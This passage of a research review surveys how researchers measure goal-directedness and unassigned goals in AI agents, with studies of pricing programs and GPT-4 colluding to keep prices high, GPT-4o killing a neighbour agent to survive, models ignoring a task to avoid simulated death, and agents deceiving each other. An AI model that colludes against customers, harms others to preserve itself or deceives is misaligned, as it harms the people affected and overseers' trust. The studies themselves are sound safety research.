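Suppose robot A stands at a fork between two corridors. The charger is at the end of one of them, its position changes at random from run to run, and A can see where it is. The candidate goal gives A +1 for reaching the charger and −1 for missing it. An observer then imagines a family of agents that pursue this goal with different degrees of reliability. A number β (beta) sets the reliability: at β = 0 the imaginary agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the charger more and more consistently. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and each member of the family is as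 random as its success rate allows, so the observer assumes nothing else about it. For a single choice among n options, the score is:

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ p(choice) − log₂(1/n)]

Here p(choice) is the probability that the imaginary agent would make the choice A actually made, and E is the average over A's choices. The observer uses the β that fits best.

If A takes the charger's corridor 90% of the time, the best-fitting member of the family does the same (its β is about 1.1). On average, the logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random choice between two corridors gives log₂ ½, or −1. The difference is about 0.53 bits. A robot that chose at random would score 0, and one that always chose the charger would score 1 bit, the maximum for two options. (MacDermott uses natural logarithms, which turn 0.53 into 0.37. The paper's own example, a mouse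 that heads for cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19 in those units, or 0.28 bits.)

The measure separates a goal from a habit as long as the situation varies. A robot that always turns left is completely predictable, but it finds the charger only half the time. Assuming that its goal is to reach the charger therefore doesn't help predict its turns, and it scores 0. If the charger were always on the left, the same habit would score the full 1 bit.

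An agent that avoids the charger 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because a negative β predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott notes that a minus sign could mark such cases. Longer tasks also allow higher scores, so a raw score is hard to interpret without the maximum for that task. For example, agent A would score 5.3 bits over ten separate choices like the one at the fork.

To detect unassigned goals, MacDermott offers a version of the measure that doesn't require the observer to have a particular goal in mind. It searches a whole class of possible goals and reports the highest score. The researchers tested it on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the assigned goal fell because a larger goal is easier to reach by chance. The score from the search stayed high because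 the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the search could score it on the narrower goal of reaching those.

This method can search for goals that nobody assigned, but only among the variables that the researchers chose to include. If they record parcels but not who occupies the charger, the score for guarding the charger may be misleadingly low. They must also leave out the agent's own actions. Otherwise any agent with completely fixed behaviour, such as the twitching creature, gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott warns that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

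A high score for the charger would not show that A wants the charger for its own sake. MacDermott proved that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. If A's choices affected deliveries only through its battery, A would score at least as high for the battery as for the deliveries, even if it cared only about deliveries. The measure also applies only to the conditions tested. MacDermott suggests that changing those conditions might separate true goals from ones that happen to predict behaviour in one setting, but leaves this for later work.

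An investigator who has only the logs of an incident can't compute the score, because that requires running other policies in the same environment. The calculation may also be intractable in large environments, and MacDermott's experiments were small.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds the objection that other agents make goal-directedness harder to measure. In its example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese and move at the same time. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Its best move depends on what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. A tester could avoid this regress by freezing robots B and C and treating them as part of A's surroundings, much as Harris and Suo froze their simulated human. The score would then apply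 to A only when it acts with those particular partners.

The paper's other objection, that different goals can predict the same behaviour, is harder to avoid. A mouse that eats cheese may be hungry, or it may want to keep the cheese from others. Similarly, "keep my battery full" and "keep B off the charger" predict the same behaviour until a tester finds a situation where they predict different behaviour, such as one with a second charger. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is a fact about how well a model of the agent fits, and that researchers should watch how behaviour unfolds in simulations with many agents. But someone still has to decide what the behaviour in a simulation is evidence of, and a score with stated assumptions is easier to dispute than an impression.

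### Effort and ability

An agent may pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still do badly at it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would give a clumsy robot that constantly took wrong turns on its way to the charger a low score, although it was doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove ability from the measurement. They asked how much of what a model can do it actually uses for the goal in its prompt:

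goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its ability − random result)

A model that makes full use of its abilities, however modest, scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, it scores two thirds.

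Measuring goal-directed behaviour is hard because it requires estimating the best result a model could achieve with its abilities. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of a small set. They could measure any block, but each measurement contained random error, and they were told that repeating it would help. The researchers first asked each model separately to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They compared the model's result with that builder's average. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions.

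Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but not to the level it was capable of. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

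The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects a stable property of each model. But all the tasks used blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the assigned goal. A low score may mean that the model is pursuing something else, but it does not identify what. They suggest that training to keep answers short could compete with careful measuring. An unassigned goal can also raise the score. Robot A delivers more parcels when it guards the charger, so guarding would raise its delivery score, and the score would not show that B and C were running out of charge.

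### Looking for the goal inside the model

An agent can also make a poor choice because it is wrong about its surroundings. If robot A drives to a broken charger, it may still be trying to charge. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by comparing an agent's moves with the best possible moves, then looking inside the model for the information behind the agent's moves.

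The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI whose internals researchers can inspect. It saw a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and walls denser. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not simply favouring one direction.

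The researchers then added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

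Nobody had told the agent to collect useless keys, so this may be a minor example of an unassigned goal. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The 75% figure is less striking than it looks, because from most squares of an open grid about half of the possible moves bring an agent closer to any given object, so a fair number of random mistakes would also take it towards the key. The key could also have merely distracted the agent. To count as goal-directed in the sense used here, the agent would also have to find another way to the key when something blocked the first.

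The researchers used probes to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to read some fact from these numbers. For each square of the grid, the probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Before the model began its written reasoning, the best probe was right about 75% of the time, and the positions it predicted for the agent and goal were on average less than two steps off. After the reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 60%. The accuracy of another probe, which predicted the agent's next move, rose from 42% to 66%, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the activations thus seemed to contain less information about the surroundings and more about the next move.

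The researchers then treated the probe's map as the agent's picture of the grid and worked out which moves would be best if that map were accurate. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves were correct on this map. An observer who saw only the moves might have blamed these mistakes on a weak or different goal, even though they were consistent with a faulty map. However, some of the wrong moves may have matched the map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid somewhat better on average than they fitted the decoded map, so the probe was missing part of what the agent used.

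Reading information from a network doesn't prove that the network acts on it. Arghal and colleagues replaced an agent's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal stood elsewhere. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the chosen move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change its choices.

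Attempts to read goals from a network's internals can also fail. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This doesn't undermine the grid results, because raw weights are harder to interpret than the activations of a working model, but it does show that two networks can do the same task with very different weights.

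The main difficulty in using probes to find unassigned goals is that researchers train a probe on examples with known answers. Arghal and colleagues knew where the goal square was because they had put it there. Researchers would have to suspect that an agent had an interest in guarding chargers before they could train a probe to look for it.

### Synergy in groups

These methods examine one agent at a time, so they could miss an outcome that robots A, B and C produce only together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups for synergy, which is information that several parts together provide about an outcome but no part provides alone.

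Suppose A and B each toss a fair coin every morning to choose the left or right corridor. Deliveries run smoothly if they choose different corridors and jam if they choose the same one. In computing, this rule is called exclusive-or:

| A's choice | B's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Jam |
| Left | Right | Smooth |
| Right | Left | Smooth |
| Right | Right | Jam |

If an observer learns only A's choice or only B's, the odds of a jam are still even. Each choice alone provides 0 bits of information about the result, while the two together provide 1 bit, which determines it, so all of that information is synergistic. If both robots instead followed one shared coin, and heads meant a good day, either robot's choice alone would reveal the result. That information would be redundant, because both choices provide the same bit.

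Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as the criterion for emergence: a group's behaviour counts as emergent only if the members jointly carry such information about an outcome that matters to the task. They divide the total information as follows:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Researchers can measure the total information and the amount each robot provides by itself. These three measurements aren't enough to determine the four unknown quantities, so researchers have to add a rule for what counts as redundant. One common rule sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. In the coin example both amounts are 0, so the whole bit is synergy.

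The coins have no goals, and neither robot is trying to avoid or cause a jam. Synergy can therefore exist without purpose, which matters for interpreting Riedl's experiment.

In that experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, did not know how many others were playing, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses by one, the total rises by ten and may overshoot the target, and if all ten then lower their guesses by one, the total returns to where it was. To hit the target, some agents usually have to change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

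Riedl randomly assigned groups to three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who loves classical music. In the third condition, agents received a character plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group.

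Riedl tested for synergy by checking whether the group's current error (its total minus the target) predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did when their separate contributions were added up. Another test checked whether two agents' current guesses jointly predicted their next guesses in a way that neither guess did alone. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data, to allow for patterns that would arise without coordination.

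When pooled, the groups in all three conditions showed synergy on both tests, but the evidence from single groups was weak. On the test of group error, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. On the test of pairs, 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups passed, but only 18% of the groups whose agents were told to think about others did, even though that instruction was the most likely to produce teamwork.

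A different measure gave the opposite pattern. Riedl calculated how much information the current guesses of three agents together gave about the group's next error. After correction for time trends and chance, this was about zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive when agents had both a persona and the instruction to think about others. The agents' behaviour aligned with the group's goal only in that last condition. Even there, the guesses of three agents gave little more information than those of the most informative pair among them, so most of the alignment came from information that the agents shared.

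Despite the alignment, the groups' success rates at the game did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups, like human teams, need both different roles and a common aim.

The results also depend on the model and the analysis. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved the game in only 5.5–14% of runs and mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering. The Qwen3 groups showed synergy but no significant alignment with the group's error. One stricter analysis of the GPT-4.1 groups accounted for what agents would do if each followed the midpoint strategy. In that analysis, only the groups told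 to think about others still showed synergy between pairs.

Riedl's experiment shows that the wording of a prompt can turn a collection of agents into a group that coordinates on its assigned task. It does not show that the group developed a goal nobody assigned, because the prompt gave every agent the goal of reaching the number, and the instruction that produced the alignment told agents to complement one another. Riedl also cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since it arises in very simple systems too.

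To apply the method to the delivery robots, a researcher would first have to choose a group outcome to track, such as how often an outside robot finds the charger free. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine which outcome, parts, timescale or redundancy rule to use, and they recommend repeating the analysis with different choices. The method can also miss a purpose that all the agents pursue in the same way. Perfectly synchronised copies provide only redundant information, so three robots that guarded the charger with identical, simultaneous movements would show no synergy, even if all three were trying to keep others away.

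## Reinforcement-learning agents that learned among other agents

The older experiments on this question used agents that began with random behaviour and learned from reward alone. These agents weren't trained on text, such as stories about machines that defend their power supply, and they received no prompts, so imitation of text and the wording of a prompt can't explain what they did. The researchers also wrote the whole reward function, so they know exactly what it leaves out.

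### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents on a grid where apples grew. An agent earned 1 point per apple, and each apple grew back after a fixed delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost points from this, so the only reason to fire was to stop the other agent from collecting apples.

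Each agent learned with its own small neural network and treated the other as part of the environment. After 40 million steps, agents trained with scarce apples fired often, while those trained with plentiful apples fired less. Agents also fired more if a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back very fast, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack, because one agent could not have collected all the apples alone. If a shortage makes guarding worthwhile for robot A, adding chargers should stop the guarding for the same reason.

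Agents with larger networks attacked more in this game, but they hunted together more often in a second one, where two "wolves" chased a prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture. Greater capability therefore did not always make agents more hostile. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and that hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour, whether that is fighting or cooperating.

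The study measured how often agents fired, which doesn't show whether they had the goal of removing their rival. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers behaviour that arises by habit rather than deliberation. Later researchers used the game as a test bed. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used it to test a way of training agents to cooperate. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) used a version in which apples grow back faster near other apples, so an agent that strips a patch bare harms every agent, including itself.

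### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a richer world with simulated physics. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among random walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them to stop the other team moving them, but they earned nothing for touching an object.

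The agents played against copies of themselves, and the training procedure reinforced whatever scored well. New strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played (approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together into a shelter and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
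| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. An agent can ride a box only because a quirk in the simulator lets it push itself along while standing on the box and holding it. Most of these strategies are useful only because of an earlier one. For example, a ramp is little use to a seeker until there is a shelter to climb into.

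Competition alone was not enough to produce all the stages. In a fixed layout without interior walls, only two appeared. When the researchers trained on much smaller batches of experience, learning never converged.

To test whether any agent that spent so long among boxes would learn to use them, the researchers trained other agents on curiosity, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a good deal when "situation" meant only where the boxes were, but far less when it meant everything they could observe. A more elaborate curiosity method increased box movement only slightly. So curiosity led to much handling of boxes only when the researchers had singled out the boxes in advance, whereas the hide-and-seek agents learned to use them without that help.

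Nobody specified shelter-building, but the reward selected for it within about 25 million games. In this report's terms, it is an instrumental behaviour that was trained in by accident. When the seekers used ramps to overcome the shelters, the hiders learned a new defence, but this took about ten million more games. The training procedure produced that defence by changing the hiders over many games. It remains unclear whether a hider could have worked it out during a single game.

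Some evidence also suggests that the agents had not acquired a general interest in shelters. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks, including building a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, though both ended up equally good. They did better than the agents that started from scratch on three of the other tasks. The researchers suspect that the hide-and-seek agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused. If so, the test is weak evidence about what the agents were pursuing.

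One variant of the game closely resembles the case of robot A and its charger. The only reward concerned food: seekers gained points by collecting it, and hiders lost the same number. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes, though the researchers had expected them to wall in the food. Harris and Suo later calculated that a position from which one agent could trap another would be valuable in their maze. The hide-and-seek agents had already learned to build such a trap. *Multi-agent safety*, in which Ngo argues that rivals supply most of the pressure on agents trained together, came a year after the hide-and-seek work.

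### Prices that stay high

In the pricing experiments, interaction produced something closer to cooperation, at the customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms each let a simple learning program set their prices. The programs could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own firm's profit.

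The method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries in the table. After each period the program updated one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q(s′, any price)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, and s′ is the situation that followed. The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts, as γ did earlier. The program chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry.

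Calvano and colleagues compared the resulting profits with two benchmarks. The first is the profit under competition, where neither firm could gain by changing its price if the two set prices only once. The second is the profit if a monopolist set both prices.

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs reached a profit gain of 70–90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

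High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. To test this, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, in one example from the shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this retaliation made the original cut unprofitable. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not retaliate, set almost competitive prices, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits.

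This is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the beam counts in the apple game, because the researchers disturbed the outcome and watched the pair restore it. But the high price depended on the two programs having learned together. When Calvano and colleagues matched each trained program with a new partner, the profit gain fell to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

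Critics objected that the programs learned too slowly for practical use and that competitors could exploit them. In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years if each period lasted a few minutes.

### Language models in the same market

Language models are trained before they enter a market, so the objection about speed doesn't apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each copy saw recent prices and its own sales, and wrote itself notes for the next period. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit but no mention of collusion or retaliation.

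The researchers tried two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit and warned against actions that undermine it. The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first prompt also stated correctly, when asked, that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, so the second prompt didn't give GPT-4 new information. The wording seems to have changed what the model attended to.

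Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Losing the original notes may account for part of each effect, but it would not explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

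A rerun in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt gave an average price of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit gain on Calvano's measure was about 43%, well below GPT-4's with the same prompt.

Later studies found that the result depends heavily on the set-up:

- Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reproduced the effect of the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, though with less monopoly-like outcomes. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected legal damages brought them close to it, and adding a competitor that priced at random lowered them further.
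- In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent with instructions to maximise only immediate profit undercut a patient rival, which made high prices harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues had found no such effect from a milder instruction to prefer earlier profit.
- *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some configurations approached monopoly prices while others settled at the competitive level. The competitive ones gave agents summaries of past prices and let them see their rivals' prices.

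Nobody rewarded GPT-4 for its prices during these runs, and the model did not change. Its tendency to avoid price wars came from earlier training, but Fish and colleagues leave open which part. They think it plausible that models learn some of it from published writing on antitrust. The agents were assigned the goal of profit, and high prices served that goal, so a human seeking profit might well have done the same. This is unassigned instrumental behaviour that appeared without training on the task.

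### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used no rewards or instructions. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes do anything. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, cut it in half and put both halves back. Programs in this language can overwrite themselves and the program they are joined to, so each run could change both.

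A program that copied itself over its neighbours emerged and took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs. Earlier researchers had achieved part of this result. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that a system called Tierra started from a hand-written self-copying program, and that the computer scientist John Koza found such programs by random search.

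Agüera y Arcas and colleagues credited interaction between programs, mainly because takeovers were about as common when they switched off random mutation. Two of them and several colleagues have since revised that account. The original team could detect a self-copying program only after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can recognise a single one, by running it beside random bytes for five generations. These are the average numbers of programs they had to check before finding the first self-copier:

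| Source of programs | Programs checked |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them working instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction was better at producing self-copying programs than blind chance, but worse than chance with a sensible mix of bytes. It was still necessary for the takeover, because programs that never interact can't overwrite one another. The original experiment measured the appearance and spread of self-copying programs together, and interaction explains their spread much better than their appearance. Neither is guaranteed. In another simple language, no self-copying program appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write in that language took 60 bytes.

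By the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, such a program is more like the rock in the pipe than an agent, because it runs the same instructions whatever happens. If somebody changed the programming language so that its copy instruction erased the neighbour instead, it would keep erasing neighbours. Assuming that the program has the goal of copying itself still predicts its effect on the population very well.

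The population as a whole is harder to judge. In one run, the first self-copiers could not tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread through the memory, and a new family of self-copiers took over. In another version, where the computer could start executing at any point on one long tape, successful programs began with a stretch of idle code, which made execution less likely to start in the middle of the working part. Both changes came about because versions that failed left fewer copies, although they look like solutions to a problem. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that the programs compete implicitly for space and running time.

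Selection therefore continued without a reward. The first self-copier can appear by chance, before there is anything to select, but it is then just a fixed set of instructions. The more purposeful-looking changes came later, once copying had begun to favour some versions over others. Reward similarly favoured some behaviours over others in the apple game, hide-and-seek and Calvano's market, while GPT-4 had already been trained extensively before it was placed in the market and told to pursue profit. These experiments are good evidence that the presence of other agents can make unspecified behaviour useful, and that learning or selection will then produce it. Such behaviour did not arise in any of them without some form of optimisation.

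## Simulated societies of language-model agents

GPT-4 kept prices high in a simulated market, although nobody had trained it in that market. Researchers have since put trained language models into richer shared worlds, with food, weapons, neighbours and a town hall. As in the market, the models do not change during a run, so whatever an agent pursues must come from its earlier training, its prompt or its reasoning about the situation. The prompt is the most troublesome of these sources because it has to describe the rules of the world, and a rule such as "you die at zero energy" can give an agent a goal without looking like an instruction.

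### Hunger on a grid

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment with language-model agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared. Agents could also message their neighbours, give them energy, use 150 units to create a new agent, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt listed these rules but did not tell the agent to survive, reproduce or do anything else.

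Agents reproduced anyway when energy was plentiful. They also gathered far more energy than they needed. A lone GPT-4.1 agent collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving on every step would have used only 400. Stockpiling in this world therefore did not depend on rivals.

To test behaviour under scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent could gain energy only by receiving some from its neighbour or by killing the neighbour. The researchers ran the trial with eight models, then repeated it with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt.

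| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Shared energy (original prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each is probably based on six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the original prompt and in one of six with the extra sentence. A gap at least that wide would occur about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence made no difference.

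In another test, the agents' assigned goal was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe. When a poison area lay in the way, and the prompt included a warning that stepping into it meant dying soon, they complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

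Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed a survival instinct from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because all eight models were trained on human text. (The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues compared models trained with and without certain text, but that text was about AI rather than survival.) The explanation also doesn't account for the five models that never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that larger models are more aggressive, yet those five include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

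The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. It described running out of energy as death, listed each agent's parent and descendants, and asked for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". People describe animals and fictional characters this way, and a model might simply have played the part. The researchers tried milder words for killing and got similar results, but they report no version in which an agent at zero energy simply stopped. They argue that GPT-4o's attacks weren't just game-playing, since it attacked less when told it was in a game. That seems reasonable, but the one sentence telling it so removed most of the attacks, so they depended heavily on how the model interpreted its situation.

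The poison test has a different weakness, which is that the poison could kill an agent before it reached the treasure. Most models advanced about 14 cells on the safe route, but even the fully compliant models averaged only about seven through the poison, so they probably died on the way. An agent that refused to enter may have worked out that entering would not get it the treasure either. A better test would have let the poison kill the agent only after it had finished the task.

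### Agents with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) examines how models behave with no task, no energy to lose and no neighbours. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself for the next one. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, but little else.

Each of the 18 runs followed one of three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies, invented a routing method in which simulated ants mark bad paths as well as good ones, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs in its code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one of these, a Gemini agent tried to predict its own next action and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own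 nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

So a language model given no goal will often adopt one, and the goal depends a good deal on the model. However, the prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that started a research project was arguably following instructions. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and the models' design, not to self-awareness.

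Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro, in slightly different versions. In Szeider's study, where it was left alone, the model spent all three runs examining itself. On the grid, with 20 units of energy and a neighbour, it attacked half the time. This suggests that the situation led to the attacks, and that the model doesn't attack whenever it is free to act. But Szeider's agents had no resources to hoard, no one to rob and no way to die, so their peaceful behaviour doesn't show that they lacked an interest in survival.

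### What the studies counted as deception

Lies are not as easy to count as attacks. In the ordinary sense, an agent lies when it tries to make another agent believe something it believes is false. Nobody can observe this directly, so each study has used a substitute measure, and these measures also include a lot of behavior that isn't lying.

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed four copies of GPT-5.4 around a settlement that used one unit of food and one of water per round and died if either ran out. Each agent could see only its own region. In every round, it wrote a private plan, could send messages, and then moved, gathered, deposited supplies or stayed put. The prompt mentioned neither honesty nor deception. In the "aligned" groups, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive, while in the competitive groups, each agent's goal was to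 end with the most resources. The mixed groups contained both kinds of agent, plus one that had to visit all four regions.

The researchers ran each type of group 50 times. Agents in the aligned groups, which shared a purpose, seem to have lied most often. Of the messages the researchers could check, 28.65% were deceptive in the aligned groups, compared with 21.65% in the competitive groups and 19.31% in the mixed ones.

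*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that describes the method in more detail, gives reason to doubt this. A program compared each message with a log of what the sender had personally observed. It labelled a message a fabrication if the sender made a claim about a region it had never visited, even if the claim was true and the sender had heard it from another agent. For example, if one agent found water at the river and told a second, who passed on the news, the second agent's message would be labelled a fabrication. Agents that work for the same settlement have more reason to pass on news, and the aligned agents did send about twice as many messages as the competitive ones. Vague wording also counted as deceptive, such as writing "some food" when there were five units or more.

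Fabrications rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last. Shi links the rise to the settlement's dwindling supplies but concedes that other things changed over the same rounds. The amount of second-hand news in circulation may have changed too. Shi chose the rule deliberately and is open about it. It reasonably measures how far agents go beyond what they have seen, but it doesn't support the claim that aligned agents lied in more than a quarter of their messages.

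The private plans are more informative. Another language model judged whether each agent had planned its deception in a given round:

| Group | Planned deception (share of agent-rounds) | Unplanned deception |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4.75% | 20.10% |
| Mixed | 10.15% | 12.20% |
| Competitive | 24.65% | 6.15% |

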